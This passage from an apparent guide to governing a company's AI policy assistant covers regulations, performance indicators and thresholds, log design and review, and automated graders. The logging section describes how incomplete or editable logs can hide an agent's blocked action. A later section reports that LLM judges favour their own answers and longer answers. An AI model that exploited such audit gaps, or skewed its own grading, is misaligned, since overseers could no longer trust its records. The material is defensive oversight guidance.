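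A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Correcting a contact address in the system prompt would not count, but replacing the model that ranks applicants might. The deployer can ask the provider which changes the assessment covers.

### The dates in force in December 2026

The duties on literacy and disclosure apply now, but those for high-risk systems start later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 25 and 26 follow these dates. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but in practice it has little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

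If the screening tool goes into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once its design changes significantly. This may happen soon if the tool uses a language model, because providers keep replacing their models and a replacement could count as a significant change. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 in any case. Discrimination and data protection law already applies to anyone who screens applicants with AI.

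### US federal agencies

For US federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks such rules, listed it as in force in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) later announced a September order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term, so anyone looking for an agency's rules should search for both terms.

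The memo's equivalent of "high-risk" is "high-impact". Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025) includes access to employment among the examples. A tool that ranks job applicants would normally meet the definition, while an assistant that explains leave policy to an agency's staff normally would not.

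If an agency's recruiters read only the top 20 of 400 applications, the other 380 are rejected on the ranking alone. The agency would then have a weak argument that its recruiters' judgement, rather than the ranking, is the principal basis for hiring. This argument is harder to make under the EU's test, because classification under Annex III depends on what the system is for.

Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, and larger ones also need an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, and keep monitoring it for harm and declining performance. According to National Law Review, the requirements also include human oversight, a way for affected people to appeal, and a public inventory of AI uses at least once a year.

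*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the instruction that agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They can grant waivers, but Brookings notes that they must now disclose them publicly.

Chief AI Officers have conflicting duties. They are meant to be "change agents and AI advocates", according to a government fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, but they also help decide whether a use may continue without the usual safeguards. Publishing the waivers lets outsiders check those decisions to some extent. Private companies don't have to publish waivers, but they could get a similar check by having their auditors read every exception the owner grants.

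### Banks

The Federal Reserve's revised guidance on model risk replaced the 2011 guidance widely known as SR 11-7. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old text. A bank should therefore check whether its internal rules still refer to it.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but a bank's generative AI assistant remains subject to general expectations on risk management and governance, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a future request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

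In autumn 2026, the regulator published a framework for its examiners that does cover generative AI and agents. Its sixteen components include accountability, performance monitoring, testing and internal audit (OCC, 2026). Controls may be stricter where failure could have worse consequences, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By that reasoning, a bank's leave assistant would need fairly light controls. The framework describes its considerations as illustrative, and the regulator expects to update it regularly. A bank can therefore use it to anticipate an examiner's questions but should not read it as a list of legal requirements.

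Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Two voluntary standards

An organisation outside these rules can still adopt a standard, and customers may ask it to. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to control its AI. Under the standard, senior management assigns responsibilities and authority. The organisation decides what to monitor, how and how often, and keeps the results. It also carries out internal audits at planned intervals with impartial auditors, which would normally rule out the assistant's lead builder. Senior management then reviews the audit findings, the monitoring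 results and unfinished actions from the last review, and decides what to change.

An outside body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the management system, so it does not show that a particular assistant gives correct answers, and it does not prove compliance with the AI Act.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. Its first edition, from 2023, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, monitor systems in use, involve assessors who did not build the system, and make someone responsible for deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also recommends periodic review but does not prescribe ISO's formal cycle of internal audit and management review, and NIST issues no certificates for the framework.

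For a company with one policy assistant, the NIST framework is probably the better starting point because it is free and the company can adopt parts of it. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense for a company whose customers want a certificate or which already runs a similar management system for information security. Neither specifies an acceptable error rate or how many conversations a reviewer should read.

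### Who carries each duty

The fictional company can add these duties to its list of named people. In the table, the head of recruitment owns the screening tool. The rows for federal agencies and banks apply only to those organisations.

| Duty | Source | Who carries it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether each use is high-risk | AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | Owner of each system, with legal advice | Dated assessment, repeated when the purpose changes |
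| Support staff's AI literacy | AI Act, Article 4 | Owner of each system | Course material and attendance list |
| Tell users they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50 | Lead builder | Saved copy of the notice for each release |
| Provide competent human oversight | AI Act, Article 26 | Head of recruitment | Names, training records and overruled rankings |
| Monitor, report risks and suspend use | AI Act, Article 26 | Head of recruitment; duty IT manager for suspension | Review notes, messages to the provider and shutdown times |
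| Keep logs for at least six months | AI Act, Article 26 | Information security manager | Retention setting and a successful test retrieval |
| Inform workers and applicants | AI Act, Article 26 | Head of recruitment | Dated notices |
| Run post-market monitoring | AI Act, Article 72 | Supplier, or lead builder if the company is the provider | Monitoring plan, data and analysis |
| Stop non-compliant high-impact uses | M-25-21 | Federal agency's Chief AI Officer | Inventory entry, published waiver or shutdown record |
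| Match controls to consequences | OCC examiner framework (illustrative) | Bank's owner of the system | Risk classification and test results |
| Audit the management system | ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Internal auditor | Audit report and corrective actions |
| Review results and decide on changes | ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Senior management | Minutes recording decisions |
| Assign responsibility for deactivation | NIST framework (voluntary) | Duty IT manager | Written authority and record of the last rehearsal |

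## Choosing performance indicators and action thresholds

Neither the AI Act nor the voluntary standards set an acceptable error rate, so the invented company has to set its own when it chooses its key performance indicators (KPIs). Each indicator also needs an action threshold, a value at which a named person must take a specified action. Without thresholds, the company may watch its error rate climb for months while everyone waits for someone else to act.

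### Who sets the indicators

The owner, who is the head of personnel services, should have the final say on indicators and thresholds but needs help from the personnel reviewer and the lead builder. The reviewer knows which mistakes cost employees money, and the builder knows what can be measured from the log and how much work that takes. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, which collects advice from US health care leaders, describes organisations where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each AI model. The company can use a similar mix of skills and still leave the decision to the owner.

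If the builders set the indicators alone, they decide how their own work is judged. Even in good faith, a busy builder will tend to report uptime, response time and the number of conversations, because the log records these automatically, while checking correctness takes hours of reading. A builder also can't easily tell how much an error matters, so the wrong opening hours for the canteen and the wrong notice period each count as one wrong answer.

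### From purpose to action

The owner begins with the assistant's purpose, which here is to give staff correct answers about policy without making them wait for a personnel officer. The owner and the reviewer then have to agree on what "correct" means. They might say that an answer must match the policy in force that day, fit the employee's situation and include everything that would change what the employee does next.

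The performance indicator is the share of sampled conversations that a reviewer marks as wrong. The action threshold is a set number of wrong answers in a week's sample. When the sample reaches that number, the lead builder has two working days to find the cause or make the assistant decline the topic.

Many teams instead start with whatever figures their dashboard already shows. They can quickly test each figure by asking what anyone would do differently if it doubled. If the answer is nothing, the company can stop reporting it.

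### What each indicator misses

IHI sorts indicators into statistical performance, outcomes and user adoption. For a policy assistant, these cover whether its answers are right, whether employees' problems get solved, and whether employees use it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also lists "process" measures such as cost and time. The invented company chooses eight indicators.

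| Indicator | What the company counts | What it misses | Paired with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | Reviewed answers that match the policy | Correct answers that employees cannot follow | Task completion |
| Task completion | Requests, such as booking leave, that employees finish | Leave booked by someone who had none left | Answer correctness |
| Handover to a person | Conversations passed to personnel or the service desk | Employees who wanted a person and gave up | Repeat contact |
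| Repeat contact | Employees who ask the same thing again within a week, by any route | Employees who believe a wrong answer | Answer correctness |
| Serious errors | Events on an agreed list, such as showing a colleague's salary | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Minor faults reported, to see whether people report at all |
| Use | Staff who ask at least one question a month | Whether they got anything out of it | Share of questions that concern work |
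| Cost | Spending per resolved conversation | Work that moves to another department | Service desk hours |
| Speed | Time from question to answer | Time spent checking the answer or asking again | Answer correctness |

Repeat contact is the easiest indicator to misread. An employee who is wrongly told that unused leave carries over has no reason to ask again, so a convincing wrong answer makes the repeat-contact rate look better. User ratings have the same weakness.

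Serious errors are too rare for the reviewers to find by reading samples. If one conversation in 10,000 shows someone a colleague's salary, the company has three such cases a month. The two reviewers, who read about 160 conversations a week, would find one roughly every 14 months. The company therefore needs automatic alerts and an easy way for staff to report such errors.

The governance team needs to limit spending as well as measure it. In *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov (2026) repeats an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had not limited employees' use.

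### A hospital model that passed its threshold

IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital, so that staff could intervene early. Its main performance indicator was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later returns than to one who does not. The model's AUC exceeded the standard threshold, but the oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct and learned that most were wrong.

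Both results can be true because most patients do not return. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will return. A model that flags 70 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900 sorts patients fairly well, but 180 of its 250 warnings are false. IHI expects care teams to quickly learn to ignore such warnings.

The AUC measured ranking, but the care team needed to know whether to act on a warning. An overall error rate can similarly mislead the owner of a policy assistant. If 600 of the invented company's 30,000 monthly conversations concern parental leave and 150 of those contain a wrong answer, the error rate on that topic is 25%, even though the overall rate is 3%. The owner should ask for separate figures on the topics where a mistake would harm employees most.

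### The hidden handover button

Suppose the builders move the "Talk to a person" button into a menu, where few employees find it. The share of conversations that end without a handover then rises from 60% to 72%. If the company's chart labels these conversations "resolved by the assistant", the change looks like a success.

Among those conversations, however, the share followed by repeat contact rises from 8% to 25%. Leaving out the repeats gives a better estimate of how many problems the assistant resolved:

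- Before: 60% × 92% = 55.2%
- After: 72% × 75% = 54.0%

At 30,000 conversations a month, 3,600 more end without a handover, but 360 fewer resolve the employee's problem. Repeat contacts rise from 1,440 to 5,400. The 54.0% resolution rate is probably still an overestimate, because it includes employees who believed a wrong answer and did not come back.

The example suggests that, for each indicator, the owner should identify the easiest way to improve it without helping anyone, then pair it with an indicator that this trick would make worse. Hiding the button lowers handovers but raises repeat contact, so every report should show the two figures together. Repeat contact has to include phone calls and emails to personnel. Otherwise, the builders could improve that figure too by making the assistant so frustrating that people phone instead.

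### When use becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people are pressured to reach a particular value. Several companies showed this in 2025 and 2026 by making employees' use of AI a target.

The best evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025, the company gave its office and sales staff an assistant that answered questions using technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them about 2% of average monthly pay if they missed it repeatedly.

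By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. But among those active in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each of the last working days accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each day in the first half. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

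Employees complained that the target took too much time, and in July headquarters cut it to 100. It announced the change in an informal memo, which some branches followed at once and others ignored for months. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced queries by about 29 per employee per month, or 30%, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Any change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from chance. The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%.

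The sales figure covers just over 500 people in eight branches, and the researchers cannot tell whether the time saved or better use of the assistant caused the rise. They also cannot measure the effect of introducing the original target, because every branch received it at once. The study is therefore strong evidence against the target of 200, but it does not show that companies should have no target. A modest, temporary target might persuade people to try an assistant they would otherwise ignore.

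Technology companies had similar trouble with counts of tokens, the fragments of text that providers use to measure and bill usage. Amazon employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which the company closed in May 2026, according to Osmonbekov. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls measures such as token use "deeply flawed" and warns against making them targets. But Terkowitz also writes that these measures correlate well with results that matter, and that long-term outcomes are slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends. Both views are reasonable, since an informative count can soon become useless once someone's pay depends on it.

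A Meta employee built a token leaderboard and took it down in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it (Fortune, 2026). *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Meta dropped AI use as a criterion in performance reviews in September. According to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company called this a clarification and said it had never used its "AI Native" label in reviews, though some employees disagreed. About two dozen employees had already sued Meta in July, alleging that its layoffs penalised people on medical or parental leave, who could not run up usage. Meta denies this (Shopifreaks, 2026).

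*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta, Uber and AT&T among the companies that now cap employees' AI use. A cap controls spending, but it can also lead people to ask fewer useful questions or to ask them through a personal account.

The invented company should track use without setting individual targets. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* recommends measuring code reviews by team so that the count cannot be used to judge individual engineers. The company can similarly report use by department. If facilities staff hardly use the assistant, the owner should ask them why. It may be because the assistant has no information about their shift patterns.

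### Baselines and false alarms

The invented company needs a baseline, the range in which an indicator normally moves, before it can set a threshold. It might record its figures for eight weeks, starting once the initial surge of curiosity after launch has passed. Questions about leave probably peak around the new year, so the company should interpret its first January figures cautiously and compare the second January with the first.

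Chance alone can push a weekly error rate over its action threshold. The two reviewers can expect about five wrong answers a week, but the number will vary from one random sample to the next. Suppose the owner orders an investigation whenever a week's rate exceeds 3%. Five wrong answers would trigger it, and chance will produce at least that many in about 53% of weeks. The builders would spend about half their weeks looking for a fault that does not exist, and would soon stop investigating.

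A threshold of ten wrong answers reduces false alarms to about one a year, but real faults take longer to detect. If the error rate doubled to 6%, a week's sample would reach ten only about half the time, and each week of delay would add about 200 conversations with wrong answers. A second threshold of 29 wrong answers over four weeks, in which the reviewers read 640 conversations, helps detect such an increase. Chance alone would reach this threshold in only about 2% of four-week periods, while a doubled error rate would reach it in about 95%.

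Repeat contact can have a tighter threshold because the company can count it across all conversations. In most weeks, chance will move the rate less than one percentage point from an 8% baseline, so 10% is a warning. A single serious error is enough to act on, so serious errors need no baseline.

| Indicator | Threshold | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the weekly sample | 10 of 160 | Lead builder | Finds the cause within two working days or makes the assistant decline the topic |
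| Wrong answers over four weeks | 29 of 640 | Owner | Stops other changes until the team has explained the rise |
| Repeat contact after conversations without handover | 10% in a week | Lead builder | Checks recent changes and reverses the one responsible |
| Salary shown to the wrong person | 1 case | Duty IT manager | Switches the assistant off |
| Monthly cost | 25% over budget | Owner | Finds the source and approves the extra spending or sets a limit |

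Other companies should not copy these thresholds, which suit the invented company's volume. A company whose reviewers read 40 conversations a week would need different thresholds and would get slower warnings.

The company should set a new baseline after a major deliberate change, such as a new model, rather than recalculating it every month from the month before. If the error rate rose from 3% to 3.3% and then to 3.6%, each monthly step would look normal, and the rate could more than double within a year without triggering an alarm. Keeping the first baseline on the chart makes a slow decline in performance visible.

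IHI's minimum for health systems is a fixed monitoring schedule, a stated list of measures with a reporting format, and thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether to keep using a tool. It finds that most organisations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, so a small company that monitors its tools with a spreadsheet is not unusual.

### Monitoring shared capabilities

When an organisation has dozens of uses for the same model, tracking separate indicators for each becomes a burden. Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals instead monitor the capabilities these uses share, such as summarising or translating.

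They distinguish older, conventional models from newer, general language models. A hospital trains a conventional model for one task on data from one group of patients, and expects it to get worse as the patients change. A general language model was not trained for any particular hospital task, so the hospital cannot assume it will decline in the same way. It may go wrong because of its instructions, outdated knowledge or the way people use it. A weakness in summarising can also affect every task that involves a summary.

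In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded appointments and write discharge instructions. In each use, the model occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. After pooling the cases, the hospital finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it can shorten the input for all three uses.

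The paper illustrates its proposal with an imagined example and does not test it in a hospital. It acknowledges that its list of capabilities is incomplete, that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring, and that a central system will fit each department's needs less closely. A fix that works for one task may fail for another. The paper leaves the thresholds to be worked out through experience and statistical quality control methods, and it recommends that each organisation name someone accountable for diagnosing a decline and restoring performance.

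Pooling cases across assistants would not help the hypothetical company much while it has only one. If sales, legal and facilities later get their own assistants on the same model, the central team could pool cases in which an assistant failed to use part of a long document. Pooling would not help with the error involving last year's leave policy, because that fault was in one department's files. The company would need to monitor the assistants both together and individually, with correctness measured separately for each.

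### When to retire an indicator

An indicator can stop being useful. Staff may learn to meet it without doing the work, the company may give the assistant a new purpose, or the assistant may pass every time, so that the figure no longer distinguishes a good month from a bad one. The owner should review the list once a year and identify the last decision each indicator changed.

A target that people are gaming can sometimes be lowered instead of dropped. The medical-device company halved its target, which removed much of the useless activity. Some gaming continued, as 11% of active employees then sent exactly 100 queries a month. Headquarters had acted on complaints about the workload without looking at the queries, and reading a few hundred of them would have revealed the problem sooner.

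When the invented company replaces an indicator, it should run the old and new ones together for about three months so that it doesn't mistake a change in method for a change in the assistant. It should keep some indicators even if they never change. For example, a count of salary disclosures may have stayed at zero for two years without affecting any decisions, but the company still needs to know the same day if a disclosure occurs.

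## Keeping and reviewing logs

Every indicator the invented company chose depends on records that someone can look up later. Suppose an employee complains in May that the assistant said in March that unused leave carries over. If the log holds only the question and the answer, the lead builder can do little more than ask the assistant again. Even if it now answers correctly, the builder cannot tell whether the fault is gone, because someone may have removed last year's leave policy from the index, or the model may just have worded its reply differently this time.

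### What each record should hold

| Item in the log | What it settles in the leave complaint |
|---|---|
| Question, earlier messages and time | Whether the employee mentioned working part-time |
| Answer as it appeared, with links | What the company told the employee |
| Retrieved passages and their versions | Whether the search returned last year's policy |
| Tool calls, with what went out and came back | Whether the assistant looked up the right person's leave balance |
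| Versions of the model, system prompt and index | Which changes came shortly before the wrong answer |
| Approvals, refusals, retries and handovers | Whether a manager approved the booking |
| User's reaction | Whether the employee complained, asked again or phoned personnel |

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, based on experience validating AI applications at financial institutions. They add the response time of each component, errors, and any switch to a backup. A log can save space by storing the version number of a document or system prompt instead of its full text, but the number is useless if nobody kept that version. Since providers often don't disclose exact model versions, the builders should record the model name the provider returns and the time of the reply, and compare both with the provider's notices.

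*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how to record and analyse the work of AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks using tools. Most logging methods in the review keep inputs and outputs, but fewer keep the permissions that applied to an action or any reasoning the model displayed. For the invented company, missing permissions would matter more than missing reasoning. If the assistant shows an employee a colleague's salary, the security manager needs to know whether it bypassed an access rule or whether the rule allowed it. Some tools try to reconstruct missing reasoning from the question and the answer, but the result is an inference and should be labelled as one.

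### Checking that the log is complete

A quick way to check the log is to compare it with another system's records. Suppose the personnel system shows that the assistant looked up 2,000 leave balances last month, but the log shows only 1,900. The log is missing 5% of the lookups, and these are probably not a random sample, because software is most likely to lose records during crashes and time-outs.

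*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two measures that this check can confuse. The first is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, which is 95% here. The second is how much of each action a reader can recover from the log. If a useful record of a lookup needs five fields and the log keeps three, omitting whose balance the assistant requested and the figure returned, the second measure is 60%.

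The company can decide which fields the log needs by listing the rules it may later have to check. One rule might be that the assistant opens a salary record only for the person it belongs to. To check this, the log must identify both the person asking and the owner of the record. If the owner is missing, nobody can tell whether the assistant followed the rule, however many events are logged. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. In their example, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt and a person has approved the second. If the log shows only the final email, the run looks as if nothing was blocked.

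Logs often omit approvals. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. A blank approval field can mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval, so the software should write "no approval needed" where that is the case.

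Once a month, one of the builders could hold ten test conversations, including one with a request the assistant should refuse, one that ends in a handover and one in which a tool is switched off. A reviewer then tries to work out what happened in each from the log alone. This takes about an hour and tests the log the way the company will eventually use it.

Most of the logging methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed run inside the assistant's software, where they can record why a call was made. Fewer record traffic at the boundary, for example where the assistant connects to the personnel system. Boundary logs can catch activity that the internal log misses, but they have less context. The invented company could keep both logs for salary records and only the internal log for everything else.

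People should not be able to edit a log that may be used to question their work. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that only allow additions, logs that chain entries together so that later edits are visible, and logs with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to justify going without such a record. An add-only log is probably enough for a leave assistant, as long as the privacy officer can still delete entries on schedule.

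### How many conversations to read

The invented company gave its two reviewers eight hours a week and based its first thresholds on a single random sample, at three minutes a conversation. This leaves no time to review conversations that someone already suspects have problems. With practice, reviewers may need only two minutes to mark an answer right or wrong. Four hours a week would then cover 120 conversations, or 480 in a four-week month, leaving the other four hours for a targeted sample, notes and second readings.

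If 3% of the 480 are wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 480), or about 1.5 percentage points. The true rate could be from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is 450 to 1,350 conversations a month. A rise from 3% one month to 4% the next could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin would take four times as much reading, or 16 hours a week.

The thresholds have to change with the sample. Thresholds of eight wrong answers out of 120 in a week, or 23 out of 480 over four weeks, would cause false alarms about as rarely as the old ones did. But the four-week check would catch a doubled error rate about 89% of the time, instead of 95%.

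Reviewers learn even less about serious errors from reading a sample. If they find none in a random sample, a standard approximation for the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the sample size. For 480 conversations, this is about 0.6%, or about 188 of the month's 30,000. To show by reading alone that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 reveals a colleague's salary, the reviewers would have to read all 30,000 and find no case.

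### Drawing the two samples

The reviewers run the script that draws the random sample from the whole week, with every conversation equally likely to be selected. They read whole conversations, because an answer that looks right may not account for something the employee wrote four messages earlier. They are not allowed to skip conversations that are long or in a language they read slowly. The personnel reviewer gets about 300 of the 480 conversations and the IT reviewer about 180, in line with their hours.

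For the targeted sample, the reviewers choose conversations where a fault is more likely or would do more harm. These include complaints, repeat contacts, questions about parental leave and anything involving a policy that changed last week.

The company must keep the results of the two samples separate. The 480 random conversations should contain about 14 wrong answers, or 3%. If the reviewers add 60 complaints, of which 40 are justified, the combined figure is 54 wrong answers out of 540, or 10%. The error rate would appear to have tripled only because complaints are more likely than random conversations to involve wrong answers.

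### Reading, naming and counting

For each conversation, the reviewer opens the policy that applied on that date and marks the answer right, wrong or impossible to judge, with a line explaining any error. Reviewers should save their verdict before they see anyone else's, including a machine's, so that it doesn't influence them. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one researcher checked a language model's labels for passages of text and had to judge each passage on its content alone. But the researcher had already read the model's reasons, which the paper acknowledges may have influenced the judgement.

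The company also needs to agree on what counts as a failure. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of students' conversations with language models, counted a conversation as a failure only when the student's own note or rating showed that it had not met their goal. That definition suits a student who wants help with an essay, but it would miss many of a policy assistant's errors, because an employee who believes a wrong answer will be satisfied with it.

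*MonitrLLM* sorted failures into six types: misunderstood requests, conversations that went in circles, unexplained dissatisfaction, factual errors, refusals or limits of ability, and missing sources. Most of the invented company's wrong answers would be factual errors, so it needs narrower types that help show what to fix. The reviewers can write free-form notes on about 100 wrong answers, group similar notes and name each group as a type. The random sample would take seven months to supply 100 wrong answers, so most have to come from the targeted sample. Once the names are settled, the reviewers count each type in the random sample only.

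| Failure type | Found in a month | Likely cause | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an outdated policy | 5 | Old document still in the index | Personnel policy officer |
| Leaves out a condition, such as a rule for part-timers | 4 | Search returned half of the relevant section | Lead builder |
| Answers when it should have asked a question or handed over | 3 | System prompt | Lead builder |
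| Gives the wrong leave balance | 1 | Tool reads the wrong field | Contract builder |
| Picks one of two contradictory rules | 1 | Policies disagree | Owner |

With counts this small, the difference between five and four is not meaningful. The owner should combine at least three months of counts before deciding that one type is growing, and should prioritize a rare fault if it costs people money.

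### Finding the cause

One fault can cause several problems that appear in the log. An outdated leave policy may lead to a wrong answer, a refused booking, a second conversation and a complaint. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a similar example, in which one planning error causes four visible defects, and looks for the earliest failure. If reviewers count four faults and assign them to four people, three of those people will be working on symptoms of the outdated policy.

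A builder can test a suspected cause by changing one part of the system and asking the question again. Payzun and colleagues suggest, for example, turning retrieval off, supplying fixed documents or trying another version of the model. For the leave question, the builder supplies the current policy by hand and asks the question ten times, since a single correct answer might be luck. If nearly all ten answers are right, the fault is in the document or the search. If most are still wrong, the builder next changes the system prompt, and then the model.

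*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of three early methods for automatically diagnosing failures from the logs of multi-agent systems. The best method identified the step that caused the failure in 14.2% of cases. Newer methods may do better, and a question about leave involves far fewer steps, but a person should still confirm the cause before a colleague spends a day on it.

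### When two reviewers disagree

The personnel reviewer and the IT reviewer can't check each other's work because neither knows the other's policies, so their deputies, the benefits officer and the senior technician, have to do it. Once a month, each deputy reviews 40 conversations that the regular reviewer has already judged, without seeing the verdicts. At two minutes per conversation, this takes each deputy 80 minutes.

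A random sample of 40 conversations would contain only one or two wrong answers, too few to learn much from. About half of the 40 should therefore be conversations that somebody has already flagged.

The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. Jarmak works through a case of 100 items in which two graders both pass 85, both fail 5 and split on the other 10. They agree on 90%, but as each passes 90 of the 100, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. A statistic called kappa measures how far they got beyond chance as a share of the distance available:

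(90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) ≈ 0.44

So the graders' agreement was less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If both had passed everything, they would have agreed perfectly, but kappa would be undefined because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100%.

When the two reviewers disagree, they reread the policy together. If they still disagree, the personnel policy officer or the service desk manager decides. The company keeps the original verdicts, because overwriting them would make it look as if the reviewers had always agreed. Similarly, in *MonitrLLM*, two researchers coded every conversation independently before resolving their differences. If reviewers repeatedly disagree about the same kind of answer, the policy itself may be ambiguous. In that case, someone should rewrite it, because employees will also be reading it in different ways.

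### Automated graders

A language model can review all 30,000 conversations. The builders give it the question, the answer, the relevant policy and written criteria, and it returns a pass or a flag with a reason. The policy must be the current version, because a model that is given only the passages the assistant retrieved will pass an answer that correctly repeats last year's rule. Ordinary software can first catch errors that need no judgement, such as a link to an expired document.

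Suppose that the grader flags 1,500 of the invented company's conversations in a month:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 | 780 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 28,320 | 28,500 |
| Total | 900 | 29,100 | 30,000 |

Of the grader's flags, 48% are correct. It catches 80% of the wrong answers and misses the other 180. Its verdict is correct for 96.8% of all conversations, slightly below the 97% that a grader would score if it never flagged anything.

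The flags still help reviewers find errors. In 480 flagged conversations, they would find about 230 wrong answers, compared with 14 in a random sample of the same size. But reading all 1,500 flagged conversations would take 50 hours a month, so reviewers have to choose which ones to read. If the owner reported flags as errors, the company would wrongly believe its error rate was 5%.

The proportion of correct flags also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If the builders cut the assistant's error rate to 1% and the grader stayed the same, the grader would catch 240 of 300 wrong answers and raise about 800 false alarms. Only 23% of its flags would be right, and the reviewers might conclude that the grader had broken.

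To check a grader, the company compares its verdicts with those of people who have not seen the grader's verdicts. A random sample contains too few wrong answers for this. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 has only two, so missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A set of 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones gives a much more precise estimate. If the grader catches 80 of the 100 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. But somebody has already noticed the errors in such a set, so the grader will probably do worse on errors that nobody has noticed. Reviewers should therefore keep reading some unflagged conversations, even though 300 of them would contain only about two wrong answers.

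The builders must test the grader on conversations they did not use to adjust its instructions. They should also keep the grader on a fixed version and test it again after every change. Otherwise, a drop in flags could come from a change in the grader rather than in the assistant.

### Biases of automated graders

Language models tend to favour their own work. The most detailed recent measurement is in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. A model's own answer may be the best, so the researchers compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank from the other seven models.

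All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Qwen models showed it despite coming last overall, so it did not depend on writing good answers.

The obvious remedies barely reduced the bias. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria for 100 of the questions, the bias was 1.26 places, so the criteria had not been reducing it. Showing the models who had written each answer lowered it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a set of 200 questions. Hiding the names therefore gives little protection, and something in the answers, perhaps their style, must account for most of the effect.

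A company that looks only at the scores a model gives can wrongly conclude that the model rates its own answers too harshly. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other models scored them, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

Longer answers also ranked higher, with a doubling in length associated with a rise of 1.31 places even after the researchers controlled for who wrote the answer. Builders who tune an assistant to score well with such a grader may end up with one that gives employees three paragraphs when they only need a short answer, such as a number of days.

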